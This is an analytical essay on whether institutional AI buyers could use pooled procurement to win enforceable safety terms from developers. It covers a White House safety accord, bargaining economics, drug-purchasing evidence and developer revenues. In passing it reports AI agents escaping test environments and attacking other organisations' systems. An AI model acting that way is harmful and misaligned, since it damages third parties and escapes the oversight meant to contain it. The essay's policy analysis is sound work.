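# Can universities, hospitals and governments that buy AI together force developers to make enforceable safety commitments?

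## Voluntary pledges, institutional buyers and what makes a commitment enforceable

AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have promised many safety measures, including testing models for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders check their precautions. Most of these promises are voluntary. A company that breaks one may lose goodwill, but usually nobody outside the company has the right to enforce it.

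Universities, hospitals and governments sign contracts with the same AI companies. Forming a buyer coalition is one way they could give safety promises some force. Members would negotiate together, or at least demand the same terms, on safety as well as price. Pooled procurement would go further, with members buying through one joint contract or one joint negotiation.

### The White House accord

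The most prominent voluntary pledge at the end of 2026 is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which several reports list as xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies "should" establish. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. In the third, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives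 reports from everyone doing this work and oversees the fixes.

The accord gave no dates. Those came on 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee is to meet and review compliance. The commitment to hold that meeting is weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

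A company that misses these deadlines faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The news site Semafor uses the word "nonbinding" in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

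### Four tests of an enforceable commitment

A commitment is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and an identified party then has a remedy. That comes down to four tests, and a promise has to pass all of them:

1. The duty is definite. "We take security seriously" fails; "we will report unauthorised access within 72 hours" passes.
2. Someone outside the company has a way to find out about a breach.
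3. An identified party, such as a customer or a regulator, has the right to act on it.
4. The remedy costs the developer something. The customer may end the contract or recover damages, or a court or arbitrator may order the developer to perform.

The accord does best on the first. Since December, companies have had a duty to hire an auditor by the end of the year, which they either meet or miss. Much of the rest is open to interpretation. The companies set their own "minimum internal standards" and the auditor judges whether the controls work, so a company that sets itself an easy standard could honestly pass its audit. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes the same objection that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

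Outsiders can detect only some breaches. They would probably notice if a company had announced no auditor by January, but they cannot see what the auditor finds, because the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The task force has separately told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That instruction may bring officials more information, but a hospital cannot invoke it.

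The accord fails the third and fourth tests because it names nobody who may act on a breach and sets no penalty for one. That leaves only the general law. David Sacks, who advises Trump, has argued that existing laws would punish companies for neglecting security. Safety advocates reply, according to The News International, that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The first case to test his argument is already in court. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing area and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball describes a class action that followed against OpenAI under a Californian statute on computer access and fraud. The plaintiffs would have the same case if OpenAI had never signed the accord.

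The accord still puts some pressure on its signatories. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the accord's vague mention of future "laws or regulations" leaves open a tougher federal regime, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Within ten weeks the companies had accepted dates. But the pressure lasts only as long as the White House chooses to apply it, and the accord gives a university no way to act if it loses patience before the White House does.

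### Who buys, and from whom

A contract can pass all four tests if the right parties have signed it. The three kinds of buyer differ in why and how they buy AI. Universities buy it for teaching, research and administration, and many already buy journals and software through consortia. Hospitals buy it mostly for clinical and clerical work. In the United States they often use group purchasing organisations, which negotiate contracts that their members may use. Governments buy it for their own departments under procurement law and can standardise their terms, as the US federal AI clause of October 2026 shows.

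These institutions get AI models by three routes. In the simplest, a university buys subscriptions for its staff and students directly from the developer. In their contract, the developer can promise anything within its power, including how it will train its next model. If the developer breaks a promise, the university has a claim directly against it.

The second route runs through a cloud reseller. A government department that already rents computing from a cloud company may add a developer's model to the same account. Its contract is then with the cloud company, which can answer for matters such as where it stores data and who has access to it. The cloud company usually did not train the model, though, and cannot open another firm's laboratory to an inspector. (Google, which sells its own models through its own cloud, is an exception.)

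On the third route, the buyer gets the model as part of another vendor's product. For example, a hospital might buy patient-record software that drafts clinical notes using a model the software firm pays a developer to access. The hospital may not know which model the software uses or when the firm replaces it with another. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, similarly distinguish providers, which create the underlying models, from distributors, which use the models to offer products.

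The route matters because generally only the parties to a contract, and outsiders they meant to benefit, can sue on it. The hospital in the example has a contract with the software firm but none with the developer, so if the developer hides a security failure, it has broken no promise to the hospital. The usual fix is a flow-down clause, which obliges a vendor to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. This works only if both the hospital's contract with the software firm and the software firm's contract with the developer include those duties. A small software firm may have even less influence over a large developer than the hospital does. If it cannot get the developer to sign, it must either refuse the hospital's clause or promise something it cannot deliver. A coalition whose members buy mainly by this route could therefore win strict terms from dozens of vendors and still have no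 claim against any of the companies that train the models.

### What buyers could ask for

Three kinds of contract term bear most directly on safety, and the hospital's note-drafting tool can illustrate all of them.

Audit access is a buyer's right to test a model or examine the developer's records and practices, either directly or through an inspector. A hospital, for example, might have the right to send a specialist once a year to check how often the model invents a diagnosis, and to read the developer's own test results on the same question.

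An incident disclosure clause requires the vendor to tell the buyer about a safety or security failure within a set time. For example, a contract might give the vendor 72 hours to report that its AI tool exposed patient records or opened files without permission.

A deployment restriction limits which models the vendor may release or use, what they may be used for, or the conditions under which they may run without added safeguards. A hospital might forbid a vendor to move its AI tool to a new model until the hospital has seen that model's test results, or to let the tool change a prescription without a doctor's approval.

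### Duties about the product and duties about the developer

Those examples all concern the product the hospital buys, but the same three terms can also apply to the developer's whole business. Audit access could extend to safety records for models still in training. A disclosure clause could cover any model, released or not, that escapes its test environment. A deployment restriction could prevent the developer from releasing a model to anyone, or using it inside the company, until it has passed a specified evaluation.

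Much of what worried Washington in 2026 falls on the developer's side of this line. Mascellino reports that the accord's language on hacking followed testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI, and four cases in which Anthropic's models got from evaluation environments onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. These failures occurred in the developers' own testing, so even a hospital with excellent terms on its note-drafting tool would have had no right to hear about them.

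Developer-wide duties are also harder to win. A developer can tighten access controls for one customer without changing them for others, but a promise to one hospital about how a model is trained changes how the company trains it for every customer. One hospital's fees will rarely justify that, though a large coalition's might. Institutions outside the coalition would get the same safer model without risking anything in the negotiation, so each has a reason to let others bargain.

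A contract can join the two kinds of duty by making the developer's general conduct a condition of the sale. For example, a developer could warrant to a group of universities that an independent auditor is examining its safety controls, and agree to send them the auditor's conclusions every year. If the warranty is false or the conclusions do not arrive, the universities may cancel and recover their fees. These terms repeat the third layer of the White House accord almost word for word, but add a deadline for the findings, a recipient outside the company and a customer's right to cancel. The universities would be demanding far less than control over training. The six signatories have already said that they will hire the auditors, though they have not agreed to share the results with customers.

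### Purchasing or legislation

Tomei and colleagues argue that purchasing can do some of the work that people usually expect of regulation. They treat it as one of four market mechanisms, beside insurance, auditing and the checks that investors make before putting in money. Their starting point is that companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot judge its risks, and they express the buyer's position in a formula from finance:

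RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

The risk-adjusted value, RAV, is the average return the buyer expects, E(X), minus a penalty for risk. The penalty is the standard deviation, σ(X), which measures how widely the return might vary, multiplied by λ, which measures how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects a tool to save it $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $400,000 and a λ of 0.5. The tool is then worth $800,000 a year to the hospital. If audit access and prompt disclosure of incidents cut the standard deviation to $200,000, the value rises to $900,000. A developer that accepts those terms can charge up to $100,000 a year more, or win the sale from a rival that refuses them.

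There is some evidence that AI companies respond to this kind of worry. Tomei and colleagues note that some have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses without a cap, to keep up their sales. These indemnities are enforceable commitments, and buyers' caution produced them. Their other examples come from outside AI. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, sets cybersecurity and reporting rules that foreign suppliers must also follow to win its business. Walmart and Apple influence labour conditions and environmental practice among their suppliers.

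These are good examples of buyers changing what suppliers do, but each buyer is a single giant customer with its own purchasing staff. Hundreds of hospitals would first have to agree among themselves. The paper's comparison with US medical device rules is weaker still. Under those rules, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the paper suggests that buyers could set similar benchmarks for AI. But device makers go through that process because the law requires it, whatever their customers want. The paper also acknowledges that strict standards can shut out smaller suppliers that cannot afford to comply.

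A further difficulty is that E(X) in the formula covers the buyer's own gains and losses and, as Tomei and colleagues note, leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. An attack by an escaped model on an unrelated company would not lower the value of the hospital's note-drafting tool. Buyers acting only in their own interests will therefore pay much less for developer-wide duties than for product duties. Universities and governments may care about the public for other reasons, but that concern competes with everything else in their budgets. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

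Others hold that only legislation is sufficient. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nineteen other organisations and five individuals asked for government-set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" (ARI, 2026). They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They acknowledged that voluntary transparency has been a step forward, but objected that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

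The signatories were writing about company pledges and did not discuss purchasing, but their complaint partly applies to contracts too. A developer can refuse a contract, though it is bound by one once it signs. Coordinated buyers could therefore stop a developer that signs from dropping its commitments whenever it likes, but they could not bind one that declines their terms or sells them nothing. A statute can bind both kinds of developer, and it can cover a model that no customer has ever used.

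A federal law would also have to pass, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. California passed a law on audit standards in September, according to The News International, and the letter asks Congress to leave room for such state laws. Buyers can put a safety clause into their next contract without a vote in Congress, but the developer has to sign it, and will do so only if it would lose more by refusing than by agreeing.

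## How pooling purchases changes a negotiation

A developer has more to lose by refusing a demand when it expects more customers to leave, and a coalition tries to raise that number. In 1952, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith suggested that large buyers have an advantage in getting price concessions from suppliers. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) explains that he called this "countervailing power" because he expected it to offset the market power of large suppliers. Economists have since found that size helps only under certain conditions, and that it often matters less than what each side can do if the talks fail.

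### Splitting the gain from a deal

The standard model of such a negotiation comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if they make no deal. A deal is worth making only if the two sides together do better than their outside options, and the difference is the gain they have to divide. In Nash's model each side receives the value of its outside option plus a share of the gain in proportion to its bargaining strength. The buyer therefore ends up with:

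B = b + β × (v − c − b − s)

Here v is what the product is worth to the buyer, c is what it costs the seller to supply, and b and s are the buyer's and seller's outside options. The buyer's bargaining strength, β, runs from 0 to 1. The seller gets the value of its outside option plus the rest of the gain. The price p that maximizes (v − p − b)^β × (p − c − s)^(1−β) gives the same split.

Suppose a subscription to an AI model is worth $1 million a year to a university and costs the developer $200,000 to supply. (All the figures for universities in this section are fictional.) If the sale falls through, the university can buy a rival's product that would leave it $400,000 better off than having no AI at all, while the developer gets nothing. The sale creates $800,000 of value, so the gain from agreeing is $400,000. If β is a quarter, the university gets $100,000 of that gain on top of the $400,000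 it could have had from the rival. It therefore pays $500,000, and the developer makes a profit of $300,000. If a better rival raised the university's outside option to $600,000, the price would fall to $350,000.

Now suppose 200 identical universities negotiate as one. The value, the cost and the outside option are all 200 times as large, so the gain is too. The coalition pays $100 million, which is still $500,000 each. Pooling gains the universities nothing unless it also changes their bargaining strength, their outside option or the developer's loss per customer.

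### When size helps

Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, showed that buyers gain bargaining power by merging if each further lost customer hurts the seller more than the last one did. When a university negotiates alone, the developer assumes that its other customers will stay, so it risks only the first and mildest loss. A coalition also puts the later, more painful losses at stake. If each further loss hurts less, merging weakens the buyers. Chipty and Snyder estimated that this was the case in US cable television, and concluded that cable operators merged to become more efficient, not to bargain better with programme suppliers.

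Normann, Ruffle and Snyder tested the theory in a laboratory with 72 participants (*Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, 2007). In each market, one seller could supply four units. Two small buyers wanted one unit each, a large buyer wanted two, and every buyer valued a unit at 100. In one version, the seller's cost for each additional unit rose steeply, from 0 to 5, 15 and then 60. A seller that turned away a small buyer saved the 60 it would have spent on the last unit, so a small buyer had to bid at least 60. Turning away the large buyer saved 60 plus 15, or 37.5 per unit, so the large buyer could bid much less per unit.

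The large buyers bid 12% less per unit than the small buyers, but the theory predicted a gap of more than a third. When the seller's costs were constant or falling, large and small buyers bid almost the same.

It is unclear which version an AI developer resembles. Once a developer has trained a model, its cost of serving each additional university is mostly computing and may be roughly constant, which would give a coalition no advantage. But a developer can probably replace one lost university within months, but not 200, and a mass departure might lead other customers to reconsider. A developer short of chips might hardly mind either loss, since it could sell the freed capacity to someone else.

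Size also has a disadvantage for the buyer. Inderst and Montez (2019) point out in *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations* that a large group is harder for rival sellers to absorb. If serving extra customers gets more expensive as a seller expands, a large buyer pays more to move its demand elsewhere and so depends more on each seller. A rival developer could easily take on one university, but it would need a lot of spare computing capacity to take on two hundred in the same month.

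Pooling may also help for a simpler reason, which probably fits AI contracts better. Many small buyers do not bargain. They accept the listed price and the standard terms, which in Nash's model means that β is zero. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2020), in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries*, assume that separate public buyers of medicines behave this way, but that a central agency buying for all of them can negotiate. In their model, pooling then lowers prices whatever the shape of the seller's costs. A university that accepts a developer's standard terms is in the same position on safety, and a coalition might at least let it negotiate. But the model assumes that pooling creates bargaining strength, without explaining how.

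### The ability to refuse

Ellison and Snyder's study suggests that buyers' bargaining power comes mainly from being able to buy something else. It covered virtually all prescription antibiotics sold in the United States between January 1992 and August 1996. Drugstore chains buy more than independent stores, but both have to supply what the doctor prescribed. The chains got no discount on drugs still under patent, and paid at most about 2% less for drugs whose patents had expired.

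Hospitals can leave a manufacturer's drug off their formulary, the list of medicines their doctors may prescribe. Ellison and Snyder found that hospitals paid about 8% less than drugstores for patented antibiotics and 33% less for branded antibiotics that faced generic competition. They could not compare the sizes of hospitals and drugstores, so size may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain much because drugstore chains received only tiny discounts.

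A coalition of universities whose staff insist on one particular model is therefore like a large drugstore chain. To bargain as the hospitals do, it must have another model that its members would actually use, or be willing to go without one, as some library consortia have gone without journals.

### Adding a safety term

A developer that receives a demand for a safety term, at no extra charge, has to compare two losses. It should accept if:

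q × L > k + g

If the developer refuses the term, the coalition leaves with probability q, and the developer then loses L in profit. If the developer agrees, providing the term to the coalition costs it k, and having to grant the term to everyone else costs it g.

Suppose the universities ask for an annual independent audit of the developer's safety controls, with the findings sent to them. The audit costs $5 million a year, including staff time. Other customers will soon ask for the findings too, and supplying them costs another $1 million in legal work and contract changes. Each university brings in the $300,000 profit from the earlier example, and the developer estimates a 20% chance of a walkout. The universities could instead demand that each of them send its own inspector, costing the developer $100,000 per visit.

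| | One university | 200 universities |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | $300,000 | $60 million |
| Expected loss from refusing (20%) | $60,000 | $12 million |
| Cost of one shared audit, including g | $6 million | $6 million |
| Developer's answer on the audit | Refuses | Accepts |
| Cost of separate inspections, before g | $100,000 | $20 million |
| Developer's answer on inspections | Refuses | Refuses |

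The shared audit suits pooling because its cost stays the same as more buyers join, while the threat to the developer grows. With separate inspections, the cost grows in step with the threat, so 200 universities are in no stronger a position than one. If the developer also had to offer inspections to 1,000 other customers, the cost would rise by another $100 million.

Even cheap inspections would be hard to win if the developer had to offer them to every customer. At $50,000 a visit, a single university could succeed on its own, because its threat is worth $60,000, but only if no other customer found out. Once all 1,200 customers can claim the same right, it costs the developer $60 million a year. A coalition would then need more than 1,000 of them as members to make refusing more expensive than agreeing.

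Incident disclosure resembles the shared audit in this respect, because most of the expense comes from detecting failures and deciding what to report. Each extra recipient adds little beyond some legal exposure. The cost of restricting deployment depends on the restriction. If each hospital can veto a change of model, the developer may have to maintain many versions at once, and its costs grow with every buyer. The hospitals could avoid this by agreeing on one approved version. Delaying a model's release for everyone costs the same however many buyers demand it, but that cost could be enormous. If the delay cost $200 million, the coalition would need 3,334 universities at the same odds.

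The result depends heavily on q, the developer's estimate of the chance that the coalition will walk out. If q is 10% or less, even 200 universities fail to get the audit. The profit at stake matters just as much, and for real developers that depends on how much of their business comes from such institutions.

The universities could also pay for an audit. If 200 of them split the cost of a $6 million annual audit, each would pay $30,000 a year, or 6% on top of its subscription, while a university acting alone would have to pay the full $6 million. They could do this without threatening the developer, as long as members think the audit is worth $30,000 and the developer is willing to allow it in exchange for the money.

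### How a coalition comes apart

In the example, the threat works with as few as 101 of the 200 universities, so 99 could drop out without changing the outcome and still use a model from an audited developer. Staying in takes staff time and risks the loss of a service that students and researchers rely on. It is rational for each university to let the others take that risk, but if 100 do, nobody gets the audit.

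The developer can encourage universities to withdraw from the coalition. Suppose it privately offers 20 well-known universities a discount of $30,000 each to withdraw, which costs it $600,000. Their departure makes the coalition look weak, and the developer now estimates only a 5% chance that the remaining 180 will stop buying from it. Its expected loss from them is $2.7 million. With the discounts, the total is $3.3 million, which is less than the cost of the audit.

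The largest members are likely to leave the coalition first. *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2002), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports a pilot study of 18 hospitals in one American metropolitan area. Hospitals with more than 500 beds often got lower prices on their own than through a purchasing group, while small and medium-sized hospitals were more likely to save through the group. A big research university may likewise have direct access to a developer's management, and its departure would reduce the coalition's spending the most.

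Members of a purchasing group may also buy outside it. AHRMM, a professional body for hospital supply managers, reported a survey of American hospitals in *Report Demonstrates Hospitals Value Group Purchasing Organizations*. In the survey, 90% of hospitals used a national purchasing group, but they sent only 56% of their product purchases through their main one. A developer facing a coalition like this can expect many members to keep buying its products regardless of what the coalition decides.

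Members also want different things. A hospital may care most about prompt notice of leaked patient records, while a computer science department wants the newest model and would resent any restriction that delayed it. If the developer offers the hospital its notice clause, the department has no reason to keep pressing for other safety commitments.

Members of a buying group may also prefer different suppliers. *Regional Purchasing Groups and Hospital Medicine Prices* (Toulemon, 2017) describes research by Matthew Grennan on coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Surgeons largely choose the stents, and hospitals favour different makes. Grennan's simulations suggest that charging merged hospitals a uniform price would weaken competition between manufacturers, so the hospitals would need a large gain in bargaining power just to avoid paying more. Ellison and Snyder cite a theory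 with the opposite result, in which a group with mixed tastes makes suppliers compete harder because the group treats them as more interchangeable than its members would individually. This requires the group to be able to commit all its members to one supplier, which may be as hard with professors who prefer a particular AI model as with surgeons who prefer a particular stent.

### Holding the members together

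One way to protect early signers is a pledge that binds members only once enough have joined. If the threshold is 150 universities, the first to sign owes nothing until 149 others have signed. This removes the fear of being left alone but not the temptation to stay out, since the 151st university can still benefit from the others' bargaining without joining. Requiring every eligible university to sign would make each signature decisive, but then a single defection would make the negotiation fail.

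Real purchasing schemes also use thresholds, though usually to set a price. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, runs a pooled purchasing scheme for countries. The price a country pays can depend on whether the combined order reaches a volume agreed with the manufacturer (Wang and Zahur, 2024, *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*).

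A joint contract goes further, because a member that leaves loses its terms. Hospital groups also reward loyalty. According to GAO, a hospital that bought only a quarter of its stents from one manufacturer could pay nearly three times as much per stent as a hospital that bought all its stents from that manufacturer. One group, HealthTrust, did not let its members belong to any other group. A safety coalition could similarly give only its members the auditor's findings and the right to cancel if those findings are bad. Outsiders would still benefit from any improvement in the model.

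A coalition needs someone to negotiate its joint contract, and who pays that negotiator can affect the bargaining. American hospital purchasing groups are funded largely by vendor fees, usually a percentage of what the hospitals spend. Small manufacturers complained to GAO that this gives the groups a reason not to seek the lowest price. The groups answered that membership is voluntary, so they have to serve the hospitals to keep them as members. A coalition that asks a developer for audit access would be safer paying its negotiator from members' dues.

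A clause that extends the best terms to all members deters private discounts. If the developer offers a $30,000 discount to 20 of the 200 members, having to match it for the rest raises its cost from $600,000 to $6 million. The clause also has to cover universities that have recently left the group, or the developer will make leaving a condition of the discount. The drawback is that a developer that must extend every concession will make fewer of them, which does little harm when the concession is a copy of an audit report but a lot when it is an inspector's visit.

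All three devices also have to comply with antitrust law, especially if the members promise one another to refuse a supplier.

### What pooling has done to prices

Most of the measured evidence concerns medicines. Dubois and colleagues studied purchases of 40 drugs in seven low- and middle-income countries, mainly between 2015 and 2017. Some governments bought the same drug both centrally and through separate institutions, and private buyers also bought it, so the researchers could compare prices within one country and year. Centrally bought drugs initially appeared 40 to 44% cheaper. The difference fell to about 33% when the researchers compared identical products, and to 15% when they also corrected for how governments choose which drugs to centralise.

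The saving depended on competition between suppliers. Dubois and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A monopoly scores 100%, two equal firms 50% and three equal firms 33%. In their corrected estimate, the advantage of central purchasing disappeared at a score of about 46%. This is worrying for AI buyers because a coalition whose members would accept models from only two developers of similar size would be just past the point where pooling stopped lowering drug prices.

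Toulemon found the same pattern in French public hospitals. She compared price changes at 52 hospitals that joined regional purchasing groups between 2009 and 2014 with price changes at other hospitals in the same years. Joining a group lowered the prices of expensive medicines by about 2% on average. It lowered prices by 7.5% for medicines that had competitors and had no effect on the prices of those without any. The French system exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because the state negotiates reimbursement rates with manufacturers and leaves hospitals little room to bargain over a medicine that has no competitors.

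In a much larger study, covering 106 countries from 2007 to 2017, Wang and Zahur estimate that a country that switched from buying directly from manufacturers to buying only through the Global Fund's scheme would pay 30% less on average. Buying through United Nations agencies would save 23%. Pooling within one country worked best for large buyers and competitive markets, which fits the results of Dubois and Toulemon, but international pooling worked best for small buyers and for drugs with few suppliers. If AI follows the same pattern, an international coalition would have a better chance than a national one against a handful of developers. The comparison with AI is loose, however, because these were mostly off-patent drugs.

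The results for hospital equipment are less encouraging. GAO's pilot study compared prices for pacemakers and safety needles, mostly from 2000. Hospitals using a group's contract paid up to 26% less for some pacemakers than hospitals negotiating alone, but up to 39% more for others. The largest groups did no better than smaller ones. The study shows that group contracts don't always lower prices, but its sample was small and its data left out manufacturers' rebates, so it can't show how often this happens.

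*Mergers and marginal costs* (Craig, Grennan and Swanson, 2021) studied American hospitals that merged between 2009 and 2015. A merged hospital system has one owner, so it should have much less trouble with defectors and free-riders than a voluntary buying group. Yet the acquired hospitals saved only 1.9% on supplies, and the hospitals that acquired them had no significant savings. A lack of unity is therefore unlikely to explain why the savings were so small.

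### Why prices are a weak guide to safety terms

Price studies give a rough idea of how much suppliers will give up. The 200 universities in the example together pay $100 million a year. A 7.5% discount, like the one French hospitals got on medicines with competitors, would cost the developer $7.5 million, more than the audit would. A 1.9% discount, equal to what the acquired hospitals saved, would cost it only $1.9 million. A coalition that could win the larger discount might be able to get an audit instead.

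But a developer may not regard a discount and an audit as equivalent. It can give one customer a discount, keep it quiet and withdraw it at the next renewal. An audit might uncover something that delays a product or helps a plaintiff, and the developer cannot easily limit that cost in advance. The developer can also compromise on a 10% discount by offering 5%, but half an audit may be worth very little.

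Buyers may also be less willing to switch suppliers over safety than over price. A hospital keeps what it saves on antibiotics, but it gains less from a safety term that mainly protects strangers. If the developer knows this, it will assume a lower q for the safety demand than for the discount, even when the same 200 universities make both demands.

Limited evidence suggests that pooling affects more than price. Wang and Zahur found that the Global Fund's scheme made late deliveries less likely, though countries often had to order earlier. Purchasing groups can also help hospitals by comparing a supplier's performance with its competitors', according to research described in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study suggests purchasing organizations could reduce health care costs*. Customers can see these things for themselves, as when a clinic's medicines arrive late, but a university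 cannot tell from using a model whether the developer skipped a safety test.

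## How much AI developers depend on universities, hospitals and governments

The 200 fictional universities in the pooling example together spend $100 million a year on AI. Anthropic took in that much about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The available figures suggest that universities and governments supply only a small part of the largest developers' revenue, and that discounts further reduce the profit developers could lose.

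### What the developers earn

Anthropic's accounts are unusually detailed because the company is preparing to list its shares. Its revenue in the latest quarter, July to September, was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing of 2 November cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion.

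Most of the money comes from businesses. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Sacra sorts customers by size and by how they pay, not by sector. Even a sector breakdown could mislead, because it would miss hospitals that get Claude inside another vendor's software.

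The best clue to the public sector's share of revenue comes from a lawsuit in which Anthropic's executives described the damage they expected after the Pentagon blacklisted the company in early 2026. They estimated public-sector revenue at more than half a billion dollars a year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but nearly 6% of the $9 billion annual pace that Sacra estimates for the end of 2025. If government sales have grown along with the rest of the business, the current share could be several per cent.

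OpenAI's figures are less precise, with 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion according to press reports. Google's dependence is harder to calculate because it sells AI together with other products. For example, the University of California, Los Angeles gives students the Gemini chatbot alongside a Google plan that also covers ordinary office software. How much of such a bill counts as AI revenue depends partly on accounting choices.

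### What the institutions pay

California State University (CSU) is OpenAI's largest university customer, according to Local News Matters (2026). Its first contract cost $17 million for 18 months. In May 2026, CSU agreed to pay $13 million a year for three more years, despite a faculty petition against the deal and $144 million in budget cuts. Students were still demanding cancellation in October, according to *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026), and the contract was still in force.

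The renewal covers up to 675,000 users, which works out to about $19 each per year. CSU can cancel annually with notice (LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*). By comparison, UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* gives a price of $144 a year, down 40% from $240.

The comparison understates what CSU pays per user, because CSU also pays for many people who never log in. The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026) reports that about 47% of staff and students have activated their accounts. CSU's spending works out to $52 for each of these roughly 250,000 people, which is still little more than a third of the Davis price.

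The University of California (UC), a separate system that includes Davis and Los Angeles, signed its own agreement with OpenAI in November. The agreement costs $1.2 million for the year starting 1 December, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026).

The US government pays for AI through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration negotiates prices for all federal agencies. The first offers, in 2025, were close to free. Anthropic charged $1 per user, and Google was still charging $0.47 per agency in late October 2026, so Google would have lost $47 if 100 agencies had dropped that offer. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies now pay Anthropic for the text that Claude reads and writes, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had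 moved to usage-based pricing a month earlier.

State and local agencies in California got a bigger discount on 4 December. They pay half price for ChatGPT usage and no monthly fee per user, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*.

### A coalition's share

The table compares some of these sums with the developers' revenue. The third and fourth rows are invented coalitions.

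| Buyers | Spending per year | Developer's revenue per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSU | $13 million | OpenAI, $13.1 billion (2025) | 0.10% |
| CSU and UC together | $14.2 million | OpenAI, $13.1 billion (2025) | 0.11% |
| Twenty systems like CSU | $260 million | OpenAI, $13.1 billion (2025) | 2.0% |
| The 200 fictional universities | $100 million | Anthropic, $67.8 billion (third-quarter pace) | 0.15% |
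| Anthropic's expected public-sector customers | $500 million | Anthropic, $67.8 billion (third-quarter pace) | 0.7% |

The shares of OpenAI's revenue are probably too high because they compare 2026 contracts with 2025 revenue. Twenty systems like CSU would have 13.5 million users, far more than any existing coalition of AI buyers is known to cover, but would provide only 2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. At the Davis price, those users would bring in $1.9 billion, or 15%.

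Each of 1,000 hospitals would have to spend $678,000 a year on Claude for the group to supply 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Hospitals that get Claude through another vendor's software would also need that vendor to join the threat to stop buying it.

Profit matters more than revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. That left about 85 cents of each dollar for research and everything else. A discount reduces that margin dollar for dollar. If an agency's usage would bring in $100 at full price and costs $15 to serve, a 40% discount cuts the profit from $85 to $45, and a 50% discount cuts it to $35.

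On those assumptions, Anthropic makes about $375 million a year from $500 million of discounted government sales. That is little compared with its total revenue but far more than the cost of the $6 million audit in the pooling example. If Anthropic thought there was even a 2% chance of losing all those customers, agreeing to the audit would cost it less than refusing. CSU has much less leverage. If half of CSU's fee were profit, OpenAI would have $6.5 million to lose and would refuse the same audit unless it thought CSU was more than 90% likely to leave.

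Delaying a new model is a much bigger demand. If a delay cost Anthropic 1% of a year's revenue, it would lose $678 million. That is more than all its expected public-sector sales, so no threat from those customers alone could justify the delay.

### What the share leaves out

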